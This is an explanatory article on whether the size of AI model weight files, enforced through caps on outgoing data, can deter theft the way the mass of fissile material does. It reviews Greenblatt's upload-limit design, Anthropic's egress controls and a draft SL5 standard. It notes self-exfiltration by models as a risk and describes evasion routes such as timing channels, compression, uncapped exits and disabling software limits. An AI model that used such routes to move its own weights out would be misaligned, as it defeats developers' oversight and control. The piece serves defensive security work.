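# Model weight file size compared with the mass of fissile material as a barrier to theft

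## What are model weights and fissile material, and what does the comparison claim?

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. The weights of the most capable models take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, and files that large take a long time to send over a slow connection. Some security researchers and AI developers want to use this to prevent theft by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A thief who had broken into those computers would then be somewhat like someone trying to carry plutonium out of a guarded plant, because the stolen goods would be too bulky to get out quickly and unseen. The comparison combines a claim about nuclear security with several claims about computer networks, any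 of which could be wrong.

### From parameters to file size

A large language model produces text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training material well. The full set of parameters that results is called the model's weights.

A computer stores each parameter in some number of bits, and more bits record the number more finely. Developers commonly use 16, 8 or 4 bits per parameter. Engineers call the step down to fewer bits quantization, and it usually costs some accuracy. Since a byte is eight bits, the size of the file follows directly:

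file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The French company Mistral (2026) reports that its open model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. Storing them takes 2.1 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1.05 TB at 8 bits, or about 0.53 TB at 4 bits. Mistral also reports 52 billion "active" parameters, a figure that can mislead anyone estimating the file size. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its designers divided it into many blocks of which only a few run at any moment. Which blocks run changes from one fragment of text to the next, so a computer needs all of them at hand, and the file has to hold all 1.05 trillion parameters.

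Developers release the same model at several precisions, so a model has no single file size until the number of bits per parameter is specified. Mistral Large 3, the predecessor, has 675 billion parameters and comes in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. By the formula, these are roughly 1.35 TB, 675 gigabytes (GB) and 340 GB respectively. Mistral says the 8-bit version runs on a single server of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips, and the 4-bit version fits on a server of H100s or A100s, which have less memory.

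### How large current models are

The best evidence of how large a strong model's files are in 2026 comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The programmer Simon Willison notes the file sizes on his weblog as the files appear on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish them. His *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives 1.56 TB for the largest model in the table below, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The figures for three models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, come from his *DeepSeek V4* (2026), *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from his numbers using the formula.

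| Model | Month (2026) | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter | Size if stored at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | about 4.5 | 5.6 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | about 4.2 | 3.4 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | April | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | about 4.3 | 3.2 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July | 304 billion | 167 GB | about 4.4 | 0.61 TB |

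All four files take up close to 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3's does because Moonshot trained the model with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that it learned to work at that precision, according to the description on NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, confirms the 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's download page for V4 Pro, which splits the weights into pieces of 13.9 GB, is tagged "8-bit precision", but 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits would take 1.6 TB, nearly twice what Willison found. If the file mixed only 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, more than nine-tenths of them would have to be 4-bit. An estimate that assumes the older standard of 16 bits per parameter will therefore overstate the file size by a factor of nearly four, at least for models like these.

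Developers do not disclose the sizes of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or a cloud partner's. The firmest statement is in the *Risk Report* (2026) published in February by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its list of controls that protect the company's weights mentions "multi-terabyte model weights", without naming a model or giving a number. Taken literally, the phrase means at least 2 TB, and file size is what matters for theft. It reveals little about the models themselves, because 2 TB could hold one trillion parameters at 16 bits or four trillion at 4 bits.

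All other figures are outside estimates. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) take a frontier model to be roughly 1 TB and ask readers for better figures. One reader replied with a range of 1 to 10 TB. The reader started from parameter counts attributed to Elon Musk, three trillion for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 and six trillion for Grok-5, and converted the three trillion into 1.5 to 3 TB, depending on whether xAI stores 4 or 8 bits per parameter. The reader also cited Anthropic's "multi-terabyte", so the estimate is not independent of the company's statement. Still, Kimi K3 falls inside the range at 1.56 TB, and one to a few terabytes seems a reasonable working figure for a leading closed model, though the upper end is much less certain than the lower.

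Some secret weights are far smaller, so their size gives them less protection. A company may take a public model and train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to the company's own work. Only the LoRA is then private. Rinberg and colleagues put its usual size between 10 and 200 megabytes, thousands of times smaller than a full frontier model. They estimate that a thief could send out a 100-megabyte LoRA within a few hours, even if limited to the volume of a small team's ordinary traffic.

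### Fissile material, egress and exfiltration

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. In the context of weapons, the term mainly refers to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with a greatly increased share of the isotope that splits most easily. The reaction sustains itself only when enough of the material is close together, so a bomb requires a minimum mass. Producing that much requires large, expensive facilities, which makes theft tempting.

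Egress is data leaving a protected network or data centre. Most of it is legitimate. An inference server, the computer that holds the weights and produces answers for users, has to send those answers out over the same kind of connection that could carry the weights. Blocking all egress would make the model very secure, but it would also stop answers from reaching users. A developer can instead limit how much data leaves per hour or per day. This limit is called an egress cap.

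Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system. An outside intruder or an employee may carry it out. A model may also send out its own weights, and Anthropic assesses "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of the sabotage pathways in the *Risk Report*. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that regulators count the exfiltration of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident, in the same class as malicious tampering with them.

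### The comparison as an argument

File size alone does not protect model weights from theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that weight files may run to terabytes, but that copying them "would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access". Over a link of ten gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, a thief could copy out 1 TB in under fourteen minutes. Over a link limited to 100 GB a day, the figure Rinberg and colleagues use as an illustration, the same file would take ten days. The difficulty of theft therefore depends on file size relative to the rate at which data can leave, which the defender controls.

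This matters because it may be impossible to keep every intruder out. Sella Nevo, lead author of a report on protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights. A cap is meant to keep working after a break-in, just as the mass of a metal stays the same after a thief has opened the vault.

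According to the comparison, mass makes nuclear material hard to remove unnoticed, and file size can do the same for model weights if data can leave only slowly enough. A defender can therefore make weights behave like bulky material by limiting how fast data can leave. This conclusion depends on at least seven premises.

1. Mass really does contribute to the security of fissile material. If guards, locks and measurement do nearly all the work, then a digital imitation of mass imitates something of little value. The evidence on this has to come from nuclear security.

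2. The defender can enforce the cap against someone who already controls the machines inside. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this is feasible because the mechanism can be so simple, either a short program that is easy to check or the capacity of a wire.

3. The cap can be low enough to delay a thief seriously and still leave room for customers' answers. Rinberg and colleagues call this the main challenge. By their rough estimate OpenAI sends out about as much text in a day as a whole frontier model occupies.

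4. The file stays big. A thief inside the system could try to shrink the weights before sending them, and every halving of the file halves the delay. Rinberg and colleagues credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits about two years before them, with the observation that text is more compressible than weights, which would favour the defender.

5. Delay leads to failure. Either somebody notices the theft and stops it, or it takes so long that the weights are out of date when the last of them arrive. Anthropic claims only that limits on outgoing data make the theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable", which is a good deal weaker than impossible.

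6. Nothing much smaller would serve the thief almost as well. AI Frontiers raises distillation, in which someone trains a new and usually smaller model on the outputs of the original. A thief content with the copy has no need of the terabytes.

7. The capped connection is the only way out. A terabyte is heavy going for a narrow wire and no burden at all on a portable drive, and this is presumably why AI Frontiers, in describing the secure facilities it would want for such work, mentions zones that ban phones and USB sticks.

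Some of these premises matter more than others. If the thief can shrink the file somewhat, the defender loses some of the delay and can try to recover it with a tighter cap. An uncapped exit is much worse, because the file's size then provides almost no protection, however well everything else works.

One objection to the whole comparison is that weights are information, so they seem to belong with the knowledge that a nuclear weapons programme guards rather than with its material. AI Frontiers draws its own nuclear parallel with the protection of knowledge. Its model is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and it takes from Los Alamos the closed town, the background checks and the separation of working groups. A bomb design can leave such a place in a notebook or in somebody's memory, so mass is no barrier to its theft.

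The reply is that although weights are information, they are harder to move than a bomb design, because no person can memorise a trillion numbers and (if the fourth and sixth premises hold) no short summary of them will run. The argument needs weights to resemble plutonium only in being hard to move, and they differ in how a theft can be detected. Stolen plutonium is missing from the store, so an owner who measures the stock carefully may discover the loss afterwards. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so checking it would reveal nothing, and the file's size can reveal the theft only while the data is being transferred out.

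## What does mass contribute to the security of fissile material?

The weight of fissile material does little to stop a thief, because one person can carry enough plutonium for a bomb. Other properties protect it more. Whatever a thief takes is missing from the stock afterwards, and the material gives off radiation that guards can detect at the exit. A bomb also needs a minimum amount, so a few grams are of little use. A large model weight file has a minimum useful amount too, and a defender can measure the data flowing out, but copying the file leaves no shortfall.

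### How much material a bomb needs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It plans these inspections around the "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost during conversion and manufacturing, so a finished bomb would contain somewhat less. The IAEA also warns against confusing them with critical masses, which are the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

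Plutonium metal in its densest form weighs about 19.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Eight kilograms take up about 404 cubic centimetres (8,000 ÷ 19.8), the volume of a cube 7.4 centimetres on each side, and weigh about as much as a heavy bowling ball.

Uranium is bulkier, by an amount that depends on its enrichment, because the 25 kg counts only the uranium-235. At 93 per cent enrichment, a thief would need about 27 kg of metal, which would fill 1.4 litres and could still be carried by a fit person. At 20 per cent, the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, the thief would need 125 kg. That would fill less than seven litres, but moving it would take several people or a trolley.

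### Spent fuel, which really is hard to move

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium. The anti-nuclear group NIRS (2018) reports that a typical pressurised water reactor uses 60 assemblies, or 30 tons of fuel, every 18 months, so each assembly holds about half a ton. While the fuel is in the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. A teaching handout from Seoul National University gives an average of about 5 kg of plutonium per spent assembly. A thief who wanted 8 kg would need two assemblies, which together hold about a ton of fuel, only about 1% of it plutonium.

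Splitting uranium atoms also leaves fragments called fission products, many of which are intensely radioactive. Someone who stood beside an unshielded fuel assembly soon after it left the reactor could receive a fatal dose. Workers therefore load spent assemblies by remote control into heavy casks. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* on spent fuel transport, the casks' walls of steel and shielding are 5 to 15 inches thick, and a loaded truck cask weighs about 25 tons, of which only 1 to 2 tons is fuel.

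According to the NRC's *Typical Spent Fuel Transportation Casks*, a typical truck cask is 20 feet long with its crash protection and holds up to four assemblies from a pressurised water reactor. A typical rail cask weighs 125 tons and holds up to 26. The truck cask weighs more than 2,800 times as much as a significant quantity of plutonium metal. It also keeps the radiation outside low. The NRC limits this radiation to 10 millirem (0.1 millisievert) per hour at a set distance from the package, which it compares to slightly more than a chest X-ray.

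A thief who got away with spent fuel would still not have weapons material. The plutonium is too dilute, and the fission products make the fuel dangerous to handle. Someone would first have to reprocess the fuel to separate the nuclear material from the fission products. The table lists the IAEA's estimates of the time needed to turn different starting materials into finished metal parts for a weapon, along with the amount of each material that corresponds to one significant quantity.

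| Starting material | Amount for one significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg (0.4 litres) | 7–10 days |
| Uranium metal, 93% enriched | about 27 kg (1.4 litres) | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | about two assemblies, or 1 ton of fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the necessary plants, tested processes and non-nuclear parts of the bomb are already in place. A group that had to build its own reprocessing plant would need far longer. The material that is hardest to carry therefore also needs the most work after a theft, while small, portable amounts of metal need the least.

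Regulators require more than bulk to protect even spent fuel. The NRC requires armed escorts, a pre-approved route with safe havens every 50 miles, and a control centre that monitors the shipment day and night. Drivers can also immobilise the truck if someone tries to take it. A 25-ton cask cannot leave quickly or unnoticed, which gives guards and police time to respond, but its weight alone would not stop a thief who had a suitable vehicle and whom no one was pursuing.

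An egress cap is meant to protect model weights the way bulk protects spent fuel. But someone who steals spent fuel has to move all of it before extracting the plutonium in a specialised plant, while a thief inside a developer's network can try to shrink the weights on the developer's own computers before sending anything.

### How exit monitors find small amounts

A person can carry weapons material, so nuclear facilities search people on the way out. According to an NRC guide on entry and exit control, guards search people for firearms and explosives when they enter, and for nuclear material when they leave the areas that hold it.

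The main tool is a doorway fitted with radiation detectors, and the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material Doorway Monitors* (2015) sets out how it works. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, which are a penetrating form of light, and neutrons. Each ray or neutron that a detector picks up produces an electrical pulse, and the monitor counts the pulses. Some radiation is always present, so the monitor first measures the background while the doorway is empty. It then sounds an alarm if

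G > B + n√B

where B is the average background count, G is the count with a person in the doorway, and n is a number that the operator chooses, usually between 4 and 10. The square root is there because random counts of this kind typically vary by about √B from one measurement to the next. A larger n produces fewer false alarms but lets more material through.

Suppose a monitor's alarm threshold is the background count plus five times its square root. With a background of 400 counts, the alarm sounds above 500, so hidden material has to add about 100 counts to set it off. If the background rises to 1,600 counts, the threshold becomes 1,800, and the material has to add about 200. Because a high background makes small amounts harder to find, the NRC recommends placing monitors where the background is low and steady, with a separate alarm for when it climbs too high. Counting for longer helps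 somewhat but creates a queue at the door.

The standard test for a monitor uses half a gram of plutonium inside at least 3 millimetres of brass. The monitor should detect it at least half the time, with false alarms on fewer than one passage in a thousand. A significant quantity of plutonium is 16,000 times the mass of this sample. If the chance of detection were exactly one half on each passage, independent of the others, a thief carrying half a gram at a time would have less than one chance in a thousand of removing 5 grams in ten trips without an alarm.

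Thieves might wrap the material in heavy metal to absorb its radiation. The NRC therefore recommends pairing the radiation monitor with a metal detector sensitive enough to find the shielding that repeated small thefts would require. Mass adds some security here because shielding the material from the radiation monitor means carrying more metal past the metal detector. The material's density also reveals it under X-rays, where it produces a bright image, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials*.

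People still have to act on the alarm. At facilities with enough material for a weapon, the NRC requires two armed guards at the monitor. Anyone who sets off the alarm walks through again, and a second alarm leads to a body search, usually with a hand-held detector.

A doorway monitor cannot detect material that leaves another way. In *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015), the IAEA tells operators to consider emergency exits, windows, drains, ventilation ducts and the waste that leaves the plant. Waste can be especially difficult to monitor. When workers clean out a pool that has held spent fuel, everything they remove is highly radioactive, so a monitor may fail to pick out a piece of fuel among it. In this case, the IAEA advises operators to have the work watched by a qualified person who can recognise fuel by sight.

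### How material accounting reveals a loss

Exit monitors check for material being taken out, while material accounting checks whether any is missing. The IAEA uses accounting mainly to detect diversion by states, but its 2015 guide applies the same methods to theft, especially by insiders authorized to handle the material.

An operator divides the facility into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, staff measure what is physically there and compare it with the records. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

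MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock that staff find at the end. The part in brackets is the stock expected from the records. Suppose an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. The expected stock is then 550 kg. If staff find only 542 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, and the operator has to find out why.

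How much an inventory discrepancy reveals depends on the form of the material. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where all the material stays in separate, identifiable units such as fuel assemblies. Staff can count the units, check their identity numbers and inspect the seals. A proper count will reveal a missing assembly, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero.

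Reprocessing plants and fuel factories are bulk facilities, which handle powders, liquids and gases. Staff have to weigh the material and analyse samples, and these measurements have errors. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, and a small theft can be mistaken for measurement error. The IAEA suggests that such plants limit how much material is accessible at any time, so that a thief would need more thefts to collect a useful amount.

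Because mass is conserved, a theft always leaves a shortfall, but the shortfall may go undetected. The IAEA's list of ways to hide one includes replacing a real fuel assembly with a dummy, overstating shipments in the records, and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Operators respond partly by dividing up the work. In an example from the IAEA, one person weighs a container and another records the result, so that a single dishonest employee cannot easily control both steps.

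### Which of these properties a large file has

The comparison fails most clearly in accounting, because copying the weights leaves every term in the MUF equation unchanged. A developer can count servers and drives, as an item facility counts fuel assemblies, but this would reveal a stolen drive and not a stolen copy. If a thief gets plutonium past the doorway monitor, the next inventory gives the operator a second chance to discover the loss. An inventory gives a developer no such chance when weights are copied, although the thief may leave other traces.

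Conservation of mass also limits what a successful thief gains. A second bomb requires more plutonium, whereas one stolen copy of the weights can run on as many computers as the thief can obtain, and the thief can pass on further copies at almost no cost. For the same reason, recovering stolen plutonium deprives the thief of it, and the IAEA counts help in recovering missing material among the purposes of accounting. Police who seize a drive full of weights, however, cannot know that it held the only copy.

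The comparison between file size and mass works better at the exit. A computer can count every byte that leaves over a network connection, without the uncertainty of weighing powder or counting gamma rays. Recognising stolen weights is much harder. An employee leaving a plutonium store normally carries no plutonium, so a reading well above background is suspicious. An inference server, however, sends out data all day, and a thief can encrypt the weights to hide their content. Monitoring the waste from a spent fuel pool poses much the same problem, because harmless material sets off the same detector.

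An egress cap limits the total amount of data that leaves, so it doesn't need to distinguish model weights from answers. The equivalent at a nuclear plant would be a limit on the total mass that staff could carry out in a day, whatever the material. Such a limit would suit plutonium poorly, because 8 kg is small compared with everything else that passes through the gates. It makes more sense for model weights if the file is large compared with the legitimate traffic.

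A model weight file, like fissile material, also has a minimum useful amount. Each answer depends on calculations that run through the whole model, so a thief with half the file generally cannot use it, although a small missing part might only make the answers worse. In one respect this favours the defender more than it does with plutonium, because a thief can combine four kilograms from each of two plants into a significant quantity but cannot combine halves of two different models into a working one. However, a thief who finds a better way to compress the weights can reduce the amount of data to send, whereas no chemical process reduces the amount of plutonium that a given bomb design needs.

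## How does a cap on outgoing data work, and who uses one?

The arithmetic of an egress cap is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in building a limit that an intruder cannot switch off.

### How long a theft takes

The shortest possible time for a theft over a single connection is

time = file size ÷ rate at which data can leave

Network rates are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file is eight trillion bits. Sending it at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times for 1 TB and for two of the open-weight models described earlier, at rates from that of an ordinary data centre link down to one megabit (a million bits) per second, which is slow even for a home connection.

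| Outgoing rate | Data per day | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (167 GB) | 1 TB | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB | 2.2 minutes | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 22 minutes | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 3.7 hours | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 37 hours | 9.3 days | 14 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 15 days | 93 days | 144 days |

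These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection day and night. The model's answers to customers normally travel over it too, and a thief who can use only a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long.

To leave enough time for somebody to notice the theft and stop it, the cap has to satisfy

file size ÷ rate > time to notice + time to stop

The faster a developer can discover an intruder and shut the connection, the looser the cap can be. A developer who needs 30 days has to keep the cap below about 3.1 Mbit/s to protect 1 TB, while one who needs only an hour could allow 2.2 Gbit/s, about 700 times as much.

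A limit on the daily rate delays a theft that nobody notices but doesn't prevent it. At 1 Mbit/s, nearly 4 TB can leave in a year, enough for two copies of Kimi K3. To rule the theft out, the developer would have to keep the total data that leaves over the model's whole life below the size of the file. For a 1 TB model used for a year, that averages about 0.25 Mbit/s. Whether a developer could serve its customers within such a limit depends on how much text those customers need.

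### Why the limit holds after a break-in

A cap on outgoing data works without identifying which traffic contains the weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB of information, whatever the method. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

An intruder who controls every server behind the link can choose which bits to send, encrypt them, scatter them among real answers or start with the most valuable parts of the file, but none of this increases the number of bits the link carries. A message of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ different forms, so it can identify one file among at most 2ⁿ possibilities. If the weights still need more than *n* bits after the best available compression, the recipient cannot reconstruct them exactly.

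A cap on outgoing data works only while the intruder does not control the device that enforces it. If a program on the inference server limits that server's traffic, an intruder who can stop the program can remove the cap. The cap therefore has to be enforced outside the servers, on equipment they cannot reconfigure.

A cap on outgoing data has to cover every connection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on interviews and other input from 21 security experts, distinguishes between the main network, the management network (which lets staff operate the machines remotely), and covert channels.

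A cap that counts only the bits in each message can miss information carried by the time at which the message is sent. An intruder who can choose among 1,000 distinguishable sending times can convey about 10 extra bits per message. This adds little to a long answer, but it could matter if the permitted messages are very short. Fixed message formats and sending times would remove much of the freedom to encode data this way.

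*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, rate limits and quotas as part of egress limiting. It also proposes a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which a message can leave the inference server only if it matches an incoming request. An intruder inside could then get data out only if someone outside sent requests, and checks on customers' identities might reveal who that was.

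Even a perfect cap protects only large files. Ten gigabytes is a small part of a frontier model, but it is enough for passwords, encryption keys, research notes and the code that trained the model. An intruder might also run the model on the developer's own servers and send out only its answers.

### Alarms and hard limits

Developers and standards bodies use similar words for two different controls. An alarm measures outgoing traffic and, when the volume looks unusual, alerts staff or blocks the connection. With a hard limit, the connection cannot carry more than a certain amount of data, whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

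Suppose a 10 Gbit/s link has an alarm that sounds above 100 Mbit/s. A thief who stays just below that threshold needs 22 hours to send 1 TB, but one who disables the alarm can use the full link and finish in 13 minutes. If the link itself can carry only 100 Mbit/s, the theft takes at least 22 hours even with the alarm disabled.

Many rate limits fall between these cases. An engineer can set a maximum rate on a router or firewall, which then enforces it automatically. But an intruder who takes over the device can raise that limit. A transmitter built to send no faster than 10 Mbit/s has no such setting, so a thief would have to physically replace it to send data faster.

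The alarm is more practical when engineers have a good reason to move a large file, because someone can approve an exception in advance. A hard limit would slow their transfer as much as a thief's, which would be especially awkward for a developer that copies new weights to several data centres. The two controls work well together, because a hard limit guarantees staff some minimum time to act on an alarm.

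### Greenblatt's proposal of 2024

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how a developer might build such a limit. Greenblatt expected that security specialists already knew the general idea, and he credited several colleagues with parts of it. His design has one set of measures for handling users' questions and another for the building and its cables.

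The computers are split between an inner data centre, which holds the protected weights, and an outer one, which deals with users. A user's question passes through both.

1. The outer data centre receives the question, gives it an identification number and sends both inward.
2. The inner data centre runs the protected model and produces an answer.
3. It compresses the answer and sends it back with the identification number. It doesn't return the question, because the outer data centre already has a copy.
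4. The outer data centre expands the answer and sends it to the user.

To compress the outgoing data, the inner and outer data centres each hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. Only traffic from the inner to the outer data centre needs a tight limit, so questions and documents of any length can go in. Much research produces large amounts of data that nobody outside the site needs, so Greenblatt would also give the company's own researchers an intermediate data centre next to the inner one, with limits on what leaves each.

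Greenblatt's building has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. A Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals, prevents wireless transmission. After training begins, only people may leave, and guards search them on the way out. These precautions are meant to make the data cables the only practical way for data to leave.

Optical splitters on the cable divide the light so that several meters can each measure all the outgoing data. An intruder who corrupted one meter would still have to defeat the others. Greenblatt suggests making some of the meters through an entirely different manufacturing process, in case a supplier has hidden a backdoor in the usual hardware. The meters could be very simple devices with no internet connection, only a display for staff to read.

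He would also limit the upload speed physically, through the cables themselves, so that sending the full weights would take a long time even if every meter failed to raise an alarm. For incoming data, he suggests cables that carry signals in only one direction, though he says he does not know how easy these are to make.

Some problems remain with the cable. Engineers need to send a little traffic over it to manage the machines, though Greenblatt expects the total to be tiny. Information can also be hidden in the timing of messages. He thinks it is feasible to keep that amount negligible, but this might require keeping intruders out of the computers that operate the cable, which is harder than protecting at least one meter from tampering.

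Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that the proposal could, relatively cheaply, force attackers who wanted the weights to break the data centre's physical security. He gave a chance of about 60% that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He was most uncertain about how much text a model produces compared with its size, which developers know much better than outsiders.

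These are the estimates of one person, who wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He had spent about four hours writing it, after perhaps 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion. The odds are useful mainly because they show that an advocate of the idea thought the strong version would probably fail.

### Anthropic's egress controls

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced much of the field's vocabulary, including the five security levels that later standards still use. Rinberg and colleagues cite it as a source for the idea of limiting egress, along with Greenblatt's post and a report from Anthropic. Anthropic had by then implemented a version of egress limiting.

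Anthropic announced its egress cap in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, including the cap, which it calls "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". The company introduced them to meet its own standard for models that might help people make dangerous weapons. It believed that many of the other controls followed established practice, but called this one more unusual and "experimental".

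The controls include a rate limit and an alarm. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expects that "over time" the limits will become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even for an intruder who otherwise controls much of the company's systems, so they were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic does not give the rate, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table above applies. It also does not claim that the hardware enforces the limit.

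Anthropic says that setting a limit also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. The company regards the controls as a step towards air-gapping, or keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. An organisation already used to sending out little data would find that change less abrupt.

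The standard these controls serve is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. It does not cover insiders who have that access, or government hackers who target the company specifically. Those attackers are the best able to get around a software limit or reach an uncapped connection. Anthropic says it plans to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in future. It does not say whether any of them affected the egress limits, but an exception to an egress cap may let data leave without any limit.

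*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, published about six months later, describes Anthropic's controls more generously than the company did. According to the paper, Anthropic uses egress limiting "as a form of strong guarantees on exfiltration". A low, hardware-enforced cap could provide such guarantees, but Anthropic had not claimed either a low rate or hardware enforcement. The company's own language has stayed modest, and the claim quoted earlier is only that such limits make theft slower and easier to detect.

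The 2025 report also doesn't show how well the egress limits work, because it gives no test results for them, such as how much data a team of hired attackers sent before someone stopped them. It does refer to outside audits, penetration tests and simulated attacks on Anthropic's security as a whole. The auditors found ways to improve the initial design, and the company says it will keep hiring outside testers.

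In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues suggest setting tighter limits for more capable models. In their extreme case, the strongest model sends out only yes-or-no answers, and a weaker model outside uses them to improve its response. They note that varying the limits this way might add nothing if every model above a certain size were extremely dangerous, because all those models would need the same severe limit.

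### A hardware limit in a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after RAND's highest security level, makes the clearest demand for a hard limit. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a collaboration of AI developers, data centre operators, chip providers and national security officials. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to do so.

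The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and adds guidance for AI developers. One of NIST's controls, SC-7(10), is titled "Prevent Exfiltration". It asks organisations to prevent exfiltration and run tests, and suggests techniques such as analysing traffic patterns and looking for hidden messages. An organisation could follow all of those suggestions using only alarms.

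Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the area that holds the weights. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it prevents theft "even if attempts go undetected". They still require monitoring as an additional layer.

The cap applies to data leaving the "weight enclave", a separate network within a single building for computers that need direct access to the weights. The enclave runs only approved and digitally signed code. It is part of a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet. A thief who slowly sent the weights out of the enclave without exceeding the cap would still need a way to get them out of the larger network.

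Such an arrangement cannot serve the public over the internet, and Thiergart and colleagues have a different user in mind. Their main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, where the model's work inside the company is worth more than the answers it could sell. They suggest several ways to keep the outgoing volume low:

- Put programs that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.
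- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.
- Combine many results into a summary.
- Send out only a general plan for an experiment, and let a less capable model outside carry out the details.

Any data too large for the cap has to travel under guard on encrypted physical media. That makes it hard to train one model across several sites, which would normally exchange enormous amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which staff carry the updates between sites once a day. They acknowledge that multi-site training may be infeasible under the rule, and list it as an open question.

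The draft also gives no number for the rate, saying only that developers should set it according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. It states that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where that is false, developers need other controls. A cap could therefore fail to protect a small but dangerous model.

The acknowledgements list Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Vijay Bolina, who used to hold the same post at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic employees. The authors warn that the people listed may not agree with everything in the draft. The list is evidence that security specialists from rival companies contributed to the work, but not that OpenAI or Google has capped its own outgoing data.

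### RAND's reports of August 2026

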